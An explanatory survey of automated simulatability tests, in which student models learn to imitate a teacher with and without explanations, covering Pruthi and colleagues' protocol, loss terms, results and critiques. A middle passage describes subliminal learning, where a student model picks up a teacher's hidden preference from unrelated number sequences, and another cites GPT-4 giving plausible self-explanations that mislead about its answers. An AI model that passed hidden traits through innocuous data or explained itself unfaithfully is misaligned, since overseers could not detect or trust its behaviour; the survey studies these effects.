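# Trained student models as automated judges of explanations

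## Testing an explanation by whether it helps predict a model

Explainable AI researchers try to give people usable reasons for the decisions of machine-learning models, most of which are too large for anyone to follow step by step. They have built many tools that generate explanations but have had much more trouble working out which explanations to believe. One test is whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do on inputs they have not yet seen. In the automated version, a second model, called the student, takes the person's place. It learns to imitate the model being explained, called the teacher, once with explanations and once without. An explanation scores well if the student learns faster or better with it. Most of the founding experiments date from 2020 to 2022 and used models that are tiny by 2026 standards.

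*Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) introduces the idea with a graduate admissions committee that accepts or rejects applications by a process outsiders cannot see. An applicant collects the profiles and outcomes of earlier applicants and tries to work out the rule. Suppose the committee had also given a reason for each past decision. If the reasons are informative, she should predict the next decisions more accurately than she could from profiles and outcomes alone, and the size of the improvement measures how much the reasons helped. "We received far too many applications" would not help her, and neither would a letter that merely restated the rejection, since she already had the outcome.

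Suppose she predicts 70 of 100 new cases correctly without the reasons and 78 with them. Her simulation accuracy, the share of unseen cases on which her prediction matches the committee's decision, has risen from 70% to 78%, so the simulation gain is 8 percentage points. She has reasons only for past cases, never for the ones she is trying to predict. Her prediction counts as correct if it matches the committee's decision, even when the committee turned away someone it should have admitted.

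### What the explanations look like

The experiments usually replace the committee with a classifier. A classifier is a model that assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. That label is the classifier's prediction, whether or not it is correct.

An attribution is an explanation that marks the parts of the input that supposedly mattered most to the prediction. For a negative film review, one might expect it to highlight "poorly acted" and "slow-moving". A rationale is an explanation written as free text, and nowadays a language model usually writes it, as Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, point out. (Some older papers also use "rationale" for passages that people highlighted by hand.)

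There are many ways to compute attributions. LIME, one of the best known, makes altered copies of an input, records the classifier's output on each copy, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The linear model's weights show which words raised or lowered the output. Gradient-based methods calculate how much the output would shift if the numbers representing each word changed slightly. Other researchers use attention weights, which control how much each word contributes to the processing of the others in many language models. The model already computes these weights, and they look like an explanation.

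### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues for separating two properties of explanations that researchers often conflate. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. The paper cites attention as a cautionary case, because some researchers had treated it as inherently interpretable until later work cast doubt on its faithfulness. To illustrate the danger, the paper describes a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst kind to give that judge.

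Asking people whether an explanation is faithful does not work, because anyone able to answer would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore conclude that human judgement of explanations measures plausibility.

Admissions can show how an explanation may be convincing but fail to help people predict outcomes. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, warns that developers may tune a system, deliberately or not, to produce misleading but plausible explanations. He compares this with admissions decisions that officials credit to "leadership" or "originality", which often disguise racial or gender discrimination. An applicant who believed these explanations would learn the wrong rule and keep mispredicting who gets admitted.

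Language models can also give plausible explanations that do little to help people predict their answers. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) asked OpenAI's GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca. GPT-4 said yes, explaining that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork, and that a BLT contains bacon. A reader would infer that GPT-4 would also say pork belly is hard to get there, but it said the opposite. Across their tests, how often such inferences were correct did not correlate with how plausible people found the explanations. Hong and Roth (2026) found something similar in a small study, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, in which 28 participants predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. Seeing the model's explanations raised participants' average confidence from 3.21 to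 4.38 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy went from 61.4% to 63.4%.

So prediction can expose a plausible but misleading explanation. But it is only an indirect check on faithfulness, because it examines a model's outputs and not the computation behind them. Inferring faithfulness from outputs requires what Jacovi and Goldberg call the model assumption: two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They list it as an assumption behind the field's tests and do not defend it. Nobody has found a direct test since, and the November 2026 thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, in which different tests rest on different assumptions and can reach different conclusions. A prediction test does answer the narrower, practical question of whether someone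 who has studied the explanations can predict the model's outputs.

### Why a test is needed at all

Attribution methods can mark very different words in the same text, so the choice between them can matter. Pruthi and colleagues ran seven methods on one classifier of film reviews and kept the top-ranked 10% of tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes) from each. Two random selections of that size would share about 10% of their tokens. The overlap was between 11% and 30% for 20 of the 21 pairs of methods. LIME overlapped with two of the other methods by 11%, which is about what chance gives. The highest overlap was 49%, between layer conductance and integrated gradients, which are closely related mathematically.

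Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 of them had run into conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One described a loan denial where bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation, which would have made the decision credible, and against it in another, which would have made the decision look like a malfunction. Krishna and colleagues then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, they either fell back on an arbitrary habit, such as a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

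Low overlap does not prove that any particular method is wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that many of these methods compute different quantities, so there is little reason to expect them to agree; two methods conflict only if they start from the same output, the same baseline for comparison and so on. This is a fair objection to reading the overlap figures as error rates. But some of the variation does seem to come from quirks of the methods. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) tested six of them on old and new classifiers, partly with artificial sequences of only commas and full stops, and found built-in preferences for certain positions and tokens. Using a newer classifier did not reliably reduce these preferences.

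Knowing that the two lists of highlighted words measure different things doesn't help the data scientist choose between them. She needs an outside standard, and she can test any method by whether its explanations help predict the model's output.

### Tests with people

This standard is called simulatability, a term that first had a stricter meaning. Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation behind the prediction in reasonable time. Few useful models meet this definition. He notes that even decision trees and rule lists, which have a reputation for transparency, can fail if the tree is deep or the list is unwieldy.

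Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, turned simulation into an experiment that researchers can run on a model of any size. In forward simulation, a person receives an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the person also receives the output and must say how the input would have to change to produce a different one. Later experimenters mostly changed the input themselves and asked people to predict the model's new output, which is easier to score.

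*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2018) first had online participants get used to a set of apartments and a model's price estimates. Participants then guessed what the model would predict for each new apartment and rated their confidence in the guess. The model had either two inputs or eight, and participants saw either its formula or only a black box. *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran et al., 2018) tested whether people could predict the answers of a system that answers questions about images. People did better than chance and improved with practice on the model, but the explanations they saw did not help.

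Hase and Bansal (2020) ran the most careful of the early studies, reported in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. They recruited 32 undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics and collected 2,166 predictions about two classifiers, one for film reviews and one that estimated from census-style records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs, predicted its output on new inputs, studied the same 16 examples with explanations added, and predicted again. Hase and Bansal kept the explained examples separate from the test items so that the explanations could not reveal the answers. They also chose test items on which the model was right half the time, so that guessing the true label would not help participants predict the model's output.

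The study compared five kinds of explanation: LIME; Anchor, which finds a rule that nearly guarantees the prediction; Prototype, which shows the most similar known case; Decision Boundary, which shows a chain of small edits that flips the prediction; and a composite of the other four.

Later papers tend to describe the outcome as a null result, which is a little unfair. LIME raised accuracy on the income records by 11.25 percentage points (95% interval ±8.83), from an average of about 71%. Prototype raised accuracy in the counterfactual tests by 9.53 points (±8.55). Those were the only two clear gains among twenty comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold, twenty comparisons would produce about one false positive on average even if no explanation helped. The other eighteen are better described as inconclusive than as failures, because their intervals were roughly 8 to 13 points either way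 and a real improvement of five points could easily have gone undetected.

Hase and Bansal also asked participants to rate each explanation from 1 to 7 on whether it showed why the system "thought what it did". The ratings did not predict who would get the next answer right. The composite explanations were among the best rated but brought no clear gain. If this holds generally, researchers cannot avoid the work of a simulation test by asking people which explanations they like.

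### Replacing the person

Testing explanations on people is expensive. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 128 of them, or 0.7%, tested their explanations on people. The keyword search must have missed some, but even ten times as many would be only 7%.

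People are also poorly suited to this measurement. Some of Hase and Bansal's participants reported that they could not remember what they had learned from 16 examples by the time they had to predict. Pruthi and colleagues add that people have their own opinions. Someone guessing how a classifier will label a film review also has a view of the review, which may interfere with simulating the model, by different amounts for different people.

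A machine-learning model can take the person's place in this test, since the applicant in the admissions example only has to learn from past cases and then predict new ones. Two groups made this substitution in 2020. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, used T5, a pretrained language model, as a proxy for the human observer because it could work through large datasets with uniform quality. They ran two experiments with people to check the choice. Doshi-Velez and Kim had already written that evaluation without people is most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the stand-in. Pruthi and colleagues emphasized scale. Their student models learned from as many as 16,000 examples, while Hase and Bansal, they wrote, could train people on only 16 or 32. In Hase and Bansal's forward test, people actually learned from 16 examples and then predicted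 16 or 32 new inputs, but the contrast in scale still holds.

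## How the student-teacher test works

Pruthi and colleagues put their version of the test online in 2020 and published it in the *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* in 2022. To score an explanation method, an experimenter

1. samples *n* inputs, x₁ to xₙ, such as 1,000 film reviews;
2. runs the teacher on each input and records its output, ŷᵢ = f_T(xᵢ), where f_T stands for the teacher;
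3. uses the method to produce an explanation eᵢ of each output;
4. trains one copy of the student on the pairs (xᵢ, ŷᵢ) and the other on the triples (xᵢ, eᵢ, ŷᵢ);
5. gives both copies new inputs, without explanations, and counts how often each copy's output matches the teacher's.

The last step yields the simulation accuracy:

A(f_S, f_T) = E_x [ 1{ f_S(x) = f_T(x) } ]

Here f_S is the trained student. The term 1{…} equals 1 when student and teacher give the same output for an input x and 0 when they differ, and E_x averages over unseen inputs. The explanation method's score is the simulation gain:

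gain = A(f_with, f_T) − A(f_without, f_T)

A negative gain means that the student would have done better without the explanations.

In the main experiment the teacher was BERT-base, a language model that Google released in 2018. Pruthi and colleagues trained it to label IMDb film reviews as positive or negative, and it labelled 93.5% of its test reviews correctly. The students' reviews all came from that test set, so the teacher had not trained on any of them. The explanations were attributions, which marked words in the reviews. Students learned from these marks through either attention regularisation, which pushes the student's attention weights towards the marked words, or multitask learning, which makes the student predict the marks as well as the label. The next section describes both methods.

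### The design choices

The students have to predict the teacher's labels, including its mistakes, so they never see the true labels. The teacher got about 6.5% of reviews wrong, so a simulator that labelled every review correctly would match it only about 93.5% of the time. The best BERT-base student matched it 96.6% of the time. If the teacher's mistakes were as common in the students' test reviews as in the whole set, that student must have reproduced nearly half of them, even if it agreed with the teacher on every other review.

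Many students scored below 93.5%, though, and a score of 92% may mostly reflect competence at judging reviews. Both copies have that competence, so subtracting the baseline removes much of its effect from the gain, but not all. Marks on "poorly acted" could make a student a better judge of reviews in general, and so bring its answers closer to those of any competent teacher. Hase and Bansal balanced their test items to guard against a similar problem, and Poché and colleagues recommend over-sampling the teacher's errors in automated tests as well. Pruthi and colleagues kept the natural mix in their automated experiments.

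The baseline is also necessary because students fall short for reasons unrelated to explanations. In knowledge distillation, engineers train a small model on a larger one's outputs, often to get a cheaper substitute. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) found that students often fail to match the teacher even on the training examples, and even when they are large enough to do so, because the optimisation is difficult. A simulation accuracy of 85% therefore means little unless it is compared with the same student's accuracy without explanations.

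The second choice is to withhold explanations at test time. Explanations can reveal the teacher's outputs, for instance by marking the first word of every negative review and the second word of every positive one. A student that saw such explanations during the test could score perfectly without learning anything about how the teacher classifies reviews.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* uses the same difference in accuracy but also gives students explanations for the unseen inputs. Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) also provide explanations for unseen inputs in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, where each explanation is a map linking the words of the source sentence to the words of its translation. Their best students gained between 20 and 36 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a reference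 translation. Some of that gain probably comes from the information the map gives students about the finished translation, since it has a column for every token in that translation. Nourbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that the setting is idealised and use the scores only to compare attribution methods.

Withholding explanations means the test can miss useful ones. For example, a doctor may want to know which line on a chart set off an alarm for this patient. Even if the explanation helps her at the time, it earns no credit in this test if it teaches her nothing about the next patient.

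Third, every method marks the same share of the text. Pruthi and colleagues kept only the top *k*% of tokens, usually 10%, and discarded the scores used to rank them. Otherwise a method could score higher by marking more words or passing on finer detail, rather than by choosing better tokens. This does lose some useful information. When students received all of the teacher's attention weights instead of the top 10%, simulation accuracy rose by 0.9 points with 500 training reviews, but by only 0.1 with 2,000.

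The value of *k* matters too. With 2,000 reviews and no explanations, a BERT-base student reached 92.6%. With marks from gradient norm, one of the gradient-based methods, it reached 92.8% when the marks covered 5% of tokens but only 90.6% when they covered 40%. Marking equal shares of tokens also makes sense only when the explanations have the same format. A free-text rationale can't be limited to a share of tokens in this way, so Pruthi and colleagues compared attributions only with other attributions and left comparisons across formats to future work.

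The last choice is which controls to include. Besides the student without explanations, one student learns from randomly marked tokens and another from trivial explanations, which encode only the label. The random control matters because a student can improve even when the marks are random. One of the students was a BiLSTM, an older and much smaller kind of network that processes text in sequence. After multitask learning on 4,000 reviews, it scored 71.1% without explanations, 75.8% with random marks and 78.1% with attention explanations. Only 2.3 points of the 7-point gain from attention explanations therefore depended on which words they marked. The rest came with random marks too, perhaps because predicting any marks at all steadies the training of so small a model.

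### Speed of learning

Here are the BERT-base student's scores with and without attention explanations, the type that did best for this student in the sentiment experiment. The students trained with explanations used attention regularisation for the two smaller training sets and multitask learning for the two larger ones.

| Training reviews (*n*) | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
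| No explanations | 91.5% | 92.6% | 93.6% | 94.9% |
| Attention explanations | 93.9% | 95.2% | 96.0% | 96.6% |
| Gain (points) | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 1.7 |

With 1,000 reviews and explanations, the student reached 93.9%. Without explanations, it reached 92.6% with 2,000 reviews and 93.6% with 4,000. The explanations therefore helped this student more than 3,000 additional labelled reviews did.

The same result looks smaller when the two students are compared at 1,000 reviews, where the gain is 2.4 points. This is partly because there was little room left for improvement. Disagreements with the teacher still fell by more than a quarter, from 8.5% of reviews to 6.1%.

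The test measures how quickly a student learns as well as how good it eventually gets, and for some tasks explanations only speed up learning. Pruthi and colleagues also tested a teacher that answers questions about a passage. Its explanations linked phrases in the question to phrases in the passage that refer to the same thing. They scored students by F1, which gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the teacher's. With 250 training examples, explanations raised the score by 7.9 points, from 25.0. With 4,000 examples the gain was 2.9 points, and with 16,000 there was no gain, so testing only the largest training set would have missed the benefit.

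Gains should shrink as the student sees more of the teacher's outputs, because it can then work out for itself much of what an explanation would have pointed to. Research on distillation has found the same pattern with a different kind of extra information. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025), distillation raised accuracy by roughly 1% with all the training data and by around 10% with as little as 2% of it. *Good Teachers Explain* (2024) trained students to match a teacher's explanations as well as its outputs, and agreement with the teacher improved most when data were scarce.

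But gains don't always shrink as *n* grows. In *Learning to Scaffold*, Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues (2022) ran the sentiment test with a different teacher, a small version of the language model ELECTRA, and with 500, 1,000 and 2,000 reviews. They trained five students per setting and reported the median. Explanations that averaged attention over all the teacher's layers brought gains of 1.3, 2.3 and 5.2 points. Explanations that used only the last layer's attention slightly hurt students at 500 and 1,000 reviews but added 6.6 points at 2,000.

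Gradient × input, another gradient-based method, showed the opposite trend. It was the best of five standard methods at 500 reviews, where it raised accuracy by 3.1 points, and the worst at 2,000, where it lowered accuracy by a point. The best method therefore changed with *n*, even over this fairly narrow range.

Security researchers have the same measurement problem when they study model extraction, in which an attacker trains a copy of someone else's model from its outputs and explanations. *SoK* (2026), a survey of such attacks, recommends plotting the copy's agreement with the original against the number of queries, and comparing how many queries each method needs to reach a given level of agreement. A single final figure may not show whether explanations saved the attacker ten queries or millions. The same advice applies to explanation tests, and the table above is a coarse version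 of such a plot.

### The whole model as an explanation

Pruthi and colleagues raise an objection to judging an explanation by the predictions it makes possible. By that standard, the best possible explanation is a complete list of the teacher's weights, because a student could load them and match the teacher every time. The weights are the numbers that determine what the teacher computes, and BERT-base has about 110 million of them, which no reader would accept as an explanation. The researchers say the weights can be a reasonable explanation of a simple model, such as a linear one with a few parameters, and they offer two replies for more complex models.

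A rule that allows only formats people can understand, such as marked words, could still allow explanations that reveal almost everything about a model. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) studied gradients, which the most basic heat maps of important pixels display. A linear model computes f(x) = w · x, where w is its list of weights. Its gradient with respect to x is w, so one explanation of one prediction reveals the whole model. For a network with one hidden layer of *h* units, Milli and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, on the order of *h* log *h* gradient queries are enough to reconstruct the model, regardless of input size. *SoK* cites an experiment of theirs in which a copy of a small image classifier reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries. With labels alone, this took 1,000 queries.

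The explanations in the sentiment experiment mark only the top 10% of tokens, a crude cut that limits how much information they can carry. There are about 10²⁷ ways to mark 20 tokens in a 200-token review, so the marks can carry at most about 90 bits. Over 1,000 such reviews, that comes to roughly 11 kilobytes, while BERT-base's weights take up about 440 megabytes. The marks therefore could not pass the teacher's weights to the student, even if someone designed them to. A free-text rationale has no such limit unless the experimenter sets one.

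The other reply is to use students whose architecture differs from the teacher's, so that the teacher's weights would not fit. This blocks little more than literal copying. A student of any architecture, given the full weights and enough computing power, could still run the teacher on millions of new inputs and train on the results. The reply also doesn't cover the example in the table, where teacher and student are both BERT-base. The other students provide better evidence. A BiLSTM with an attention mechanism, whose architecture is nothing like BERT's, went from 78.2% to 81.1% when it had attention explanations for 1,000 reviews, and that gain cannot depend on a shared design.

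A subtler version of the worry is that explanations might carry a pattern that only a similar network can pick up and that would mean nothing to a person. Something like this happens in subliminal learning, where a student acquires a teacher's preferences from data that seem unrelated to them. In one standard experiment, a language model that has been made to favour some animal writes sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers starts to favour the same animal.

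*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) measured how much this depends on the two models being alike. When teacher and student started from the same small model, 97% of training runs beat every control, and in those runs the student's probability of naming the animal typically rose by 35.3 points. When the architectures differed, 14% of runs beat every control, with a typical rise of 2.5 points. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) found a similar gap with larger models. After training on a million number sequences from a Qwen model that favored cats, another copy of Qwen named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. A Llama model did so in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers.

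Giving the student a different architecture from the teacher thus weakens a hidden channel but does not eliminate it. These experiments used number sequences rather than marked words, so they are only an analogy. Still, they suggest that a gain is suspect if it appears only when student and teacher share an architecture.

Together, the two replies deal with weight copying in Pruthi and colleagues' experiments, mainly because of the limit on the marks. But the score does not measure whether anyone could understand the explanation. Only the experimenter's choice of format can ensure that.

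### Why one score is not enough

The gain from an explanation method depends on the student, the training method and *n*. With 4,000 reviews and multitask learning, explanations from DeepLIFT, an attribution method that compares the network's response to an input with its response to a neutral reference, lowered the BERT-base student's accuracy by 1.6 points but raised that of the larger BERT-large by 1.1. For the BERT-base student with 2,000 reviews, attention explanations raised accuracy by 2.6 points with attention regularisation and by 1.8 with multitask learning.

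Pruthi and colleagues used Kendall's τ to measure how much such differences change the overall ranking of methods. τ is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Across all 21 pairings of student and training method, the average was 0.52. Ignoring ties, this means two setups on average put about three of every four pairs of methods in the same order. Changing only the settings of one student, such as its size and learning rate, barely affected the ranking (τ = 0.95). Changing the kind of student affected it much more, and the least similar pair of setups had a τ of 0.28.

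The choice of teacher can matter just as much. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, adapted the protocol to modern language models that answer questions about a passage. Their student, a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, trained on the teacher's answers with or without the explanations, then predicted the teacher's answers to follow-up questions without seeing explanations. Verbal descriptions of attributions changed the student's accuracy by at most one point. Step-by-step reasoning that the teacher wrote before answering raised accuracy by 15.3 points with Llama-3-8B as the teacher and by 3.3 points with Mistral-7B.

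Pruthi and colleagues treat the student as a random draw from a population of possible students and define the ideal score as the expected gain, also averaged over several values of *n*. In practice, they used four kinds of student and averaged the methods' ranks across training sizes. They advise others to average over varied architectures, amounts of data and training methods, and to check the results with the intended users where possible.

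Averaging across students makes the score less dependent on one odd student, but someone still has to choose the students, and there is no natural population to sample from. Averaging can also hide the most interesting results. The average of DeepLIFT's two gains above is about −0.3, so the method would appear to make almost no difference, although it clearly hurt one student and helped the other. The individual gains should appear next to the average.

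## How a student learns from an explanation

The test measures only what the student learns from an explanation. A student trained on labels alone cannot use a list of marked words, so the experimenter has to build the marks into its training. Pruthi and colleagues do this by adding a term to the loss, the number that training is designed to minimize. They use three such terms, one only for question answering.

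### Attention regularisation

To pull the student's attention towards the marked words, the experimenter turns the marks into a target distribution, α_exp, which divides the attention equally among the marked tokens and gives every other token a tiny constant. The loss is then

loss = −log p(ŷ | x) + λ · KL(α_exp ‖ α_student)

KL(α_exp ‖ α_student) = Σⱼ α_exp(j) · log [ α_exp(j) / α_student(j) ]

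The first term penalises the student for giving the teacher's label ŷ a low probability. The KL divergence measures how far the student's attention is from the target and is zero when they match, and λ sets its weight. (The paper prints a minus sign before λ, but its stated aim is to reduce the divergence, so a loss to be minimised needs a plus.) In a BERT student, α_student is the attention from a special token at the start of the text to the other tokens, and the classifier bases its prediction on that special token. The attention comes from the last layer, averaged over the layer's parallel attention calculations.

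In a 200-token review with 20 marked tokens, a student that spreads its attention evenly has a divergence of log 10, or about 2.3. If it puts half its attention on the marked tokens, in equal shares, the divergence falls to about 0.7. It reaches zero only when all the attention is on the marked tokens. The penalty grows without limit as the attention to any one marked token approaches zero, so neglecting even one can make the penalty large.

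### Multitask learning

Here the student has to predict the marks as well as the label:

L = −Σᵢ [ log p(ŷᵢ | xᵢ; θ) + log p(eᵢ | xᵢ; φ, θ) ]

The first term scores the label and the second scores the marks eᵢ. Both tasks share the parameters θ of the network's body, while φ belongs to an extra layer that labels each token as marked or unmarked. To predict the marks, the shared body has to represent which words mattered, and the classifier can use that representation too. If the marks are unrelated to the prediction, learning them should not help.

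This method works for students without an attention mechanism, such as the plain BiLSTM. It also works for free-text explanations. Hong and Roth add a weighted loss for reproducing the teacher's explanation to the loss on the answer. The drawback is that the student has to learn a second task from the same examples, and doing well on it may not help with the first. In *What to Learn, and How*, Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) found that training a model to predict human marks as accurately as possible was not necessarily the best way to improve its labels.

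### Attention alignment loss

In question answering, an explanation can link phrases instead of just marking words. One question in the data asks who plays Mabel's voice on *Gravity Falls*, and the passage lists an actress's roles, including Mabel Pines in *Gravity Falls*. The explanation pairs "mabel" in the question with "Mabel Pines" in the passage, and likewise the two mentions of the show. For pairs (φₖ, πₖ) of question phrase and passage phrase (here φₖ is a phrase, not a parameter), the added term is

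−λ · log [ (1/|e|) Σₖ α_student(φₖ → πₖ) ]

where |e| is the number of pairs and α_student(φₖ → πₖ) is the average last-layer attention from the tokens of one phrase to the tokens of the other. The term shrinks as attention between the paired phrases grows. Because the average comes before the logarithm, strong attention within one pair can make up for weak attention within another.

The other two methods can use these explanations only after a conversion that marks every word in any pair and discards the pairing between phrases.

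### A check with human explanations

Before scoring any automatic method, Pruthi and colleagues checked that students could learn from human explanations. For sentiment, they used film reviews in which annotators had highlighted passages that would encourage someone to see or skip the film. For question answering, they used expert annotations of the phrase pairs. The students, BERT-base models, learned from the human labels with or without the explanations. The table gives accuracy for sentiment and F1 for question answering, by number of training examples.

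| | Sentiment, 600 | 900 | 1,200 | Questions, 500 | 1,500 | 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 75.5 | 79.0 | 81.1 | 28.9 | 43.7 | 49.0 |
| Multitask learning | 75.2 | 80.0 | 82.5 | 29.7 | 42.7 | 49.2 |
| Attention regularisation | 81.5 | 83.1 | 84.0 | 31.2 | 47.2 | 52.6 |
| Attention alignment loss | – | – | – | 37.3 | 49.6 | 54.0 |

Human explanations can help a student model learn. A student trained with attention regularisation on 600 explained reviews did slightly better than one trained on 1,200 unexplained reviews. But the benefit depends heavily on the training method. With the same 600 reviews and highlights, the student gained 6 points from attention regularisation and lost 0.3 from multitask learning. An experimenter who had tried only multitask learning at that size would have concluded that the highlights did not help.

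Multitask learning began to help with more reviews, adding 1.4 points at 1,200. Pruthi and colleagues think the student needs more examples to learn the marking task. They suspect that all 2,500 examples they had for question answering were still too few.

The question-answering results also show that converting annotations to marks makes them less useful. At 500 examples, the alignment loss added 8.4 points, while attention regularisation added only 2.3 from the same expert annotations.

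### Removing marks

A useful score should fall as explanations get worse. To test this, Pruthi and colleagues deleted each human mark with a probability that they varied from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, then used attention regularisation to train students on the damaged explanations. The correlation between the amount of damage and the student's performance was −0.72. Students therefore benefited from the marks themselves, and the benefit grew with the number of marks.

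This is a mild test, however, and Pruthi and colleagues call its notion of quality "admittedly simple". Deleting marks makes an explanation incomplete but not wrong, since the remaining marks still point to relevant passages. The test does not cover the harder cases, which are explanations that highlight plausible words the teacher did not use, and pairs of methods that are both partly right.

The teachers in these experiments were people whose labels served as the correct answers, so a student that imitated its teacher well also did the task well. The results show that students can use good highlights to get better at judging reviews, but not that they can use them to learn a model's peculiar habits, including its mistakes, which is the purpose of the test. A stronger check would plant a decision rule in the teacher and see whether explanations that reveal the rule help students more than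 convincing ones that don't.

### What attention regularisation does to a student

Later work found attention regularisation less dependable than the sentiment results suggest. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) tested a version of it with four small language models on 14 text-classification tasks with marked words, using the correct labels as targets. It raised the average score in 6 of the 14 tasks for BERT, 7 for Pythia, 8 for ModernBERT and 6 for GPT-Neo, but many of these gains were within the variation between training runs. By the paper's interval estimates, which rest on only three runs per setting, the improvement was consistent in five tasks for BERT, three for Pythia, two for ModernBERT and none for GPT-Neo. BERT's largest gain was a 14% rise in F1 score at recognising arguments about topics absent from its training data.

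Part of the trouble may be that a student can satisfy the penalty without relying on the marked words. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, trained a classifier on short film-review sentences and guided its last-layer attention towards words that people had marked. They then measured how well different attribution methods recovered those words from the trained classifier. A random ordering would score 50. The score for last-layer attention rose from 35.6 to 78.6. Of five other attribution measures, four changed by 0.3 points or less and one rose by 5.5.

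By the last layer, each position in a text already carries information from other positions, so the classifier can attend to the marked words there while still using the unmarked ones. Ferreira and colleagues could change the other measures by forcing methods that cover the whole network to match the human marks, but the classifier's F1 score on ordinary test sentences then dropped from 94.4 to between 91 and 92.

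Pruthi and colleagues' penalty acts on the same last-layer attention. Their reported gains still stand, because those are measured on the student's outputs, not its attention. But a falling penalty during training is weak evidence that the student has taken in the explanation, so experimenters cannot use it to check whether a student that gained nothing had used the marks.

### Useful content or just more text

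A positive gain from written explanations can also mislead, much as the BiLSTM's gain from random marks did. In *Regularization Through Reasoning*, Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025) had three language models rate conversations for qualities such as naturalness and explain their ratings. They then trained a smaller model, Mistral-7B, on 10,000 of these conversations, either with the averaged ratings alone or with a merged explanation as well. Adding the explanations reduced the error in all 18 combinations of dataset and quality.

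Shah and colleagues then replaced the explanations with random words, drawn from the real explanations in proportion to their frequency. Averaged over seven test sets for naturalness, the mean squared error was 0.0179 without explanations, 0.0124 with real ones, and 0.0160 with random words. The random words therefore gave about a third of the improvement that real explanations did. The researchers suggest that the extra words act as noise that keeps the model from overfitting to the ratings.

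Some of that third may come from content, since the random words came from the vocabulary of the real explanations. Random words from an ordinary dictionary helped less, and on three of the seven test sets they were no better than no explanation. Either way, most of the gain depended on coherent explanations.

### When the gain is zero

An experimenter can deal with a misleading positive result by adding a control, but a null result is harder to interpret. The score is the same whether the explanation contains nothing useful or contains something useful that this student, trained this way, could not use.

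Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, built a puzzle that separates the two. Each input is a list of 20 numbers, and the label depends on whether one number appears more often than another. The list starts with two code numbers. One stands for two candidate pairs, and the other determines which of those pairs to count. An explanation lists the four numbers in the candidate pairs. The student learns to retrieve explanations of past examples and reads them alongside each new input, but it never sees an explanation written for that input.

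With 5,000 training examples, the student scored below 65% without explanations and above 98% with them. With 50,000 examples and no explanations, it reached only 87%. Hase and Bansal then tried an explanation that named only the two numbers to be counted, which a person would probably prefer. The student scored around 75%, about what it could get without working out which pair mattered. It probably processed the two numbers as more of the list. Hase and Bansal warn against assuming that a model interprets an explanation as a person would. A test based on this student would have scored the more precise explanation far below the more cluttered one, although both were accurate.

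They derive six conditions for explanations to help. Three concern the search for relevant past explanations. The others apply to Pruthi and colleagues' students too:

- The student can work out something relevant more easily with the explanation than from the input alone.
- Explanations of some inputs bear on others.
- The student can discover how to interpret the explanations.

Hase and Bansal moved from the puzzle to three existing datasets with human explanations. None of nine comparisons showed a significant gain, and the differences ranged from −0.35 to +0.63 points. They concluded that at least one condition must have failed but could not tell which, and they called for a procedure that could identify it.

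The first condition depends on what the student already knows. Kamp and colleagues make the same point about marked words, which may add nothing because a model already relies on similar cues. In *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?*, Saha, Hase and Bansal (2023) found that explanations from a larger language model raised a smaller one's accuracy on a set of reasoning questions from 58% to as much as 63%. When the roles were reversed, the larger model did worse the more often it used the smaller one's explanations instead of its own. The students in this study read explanations of the questions they were answering, and were scored on correct answers rather than agreement with the teacher. But in simulation too, an explanation can help one student and not another.

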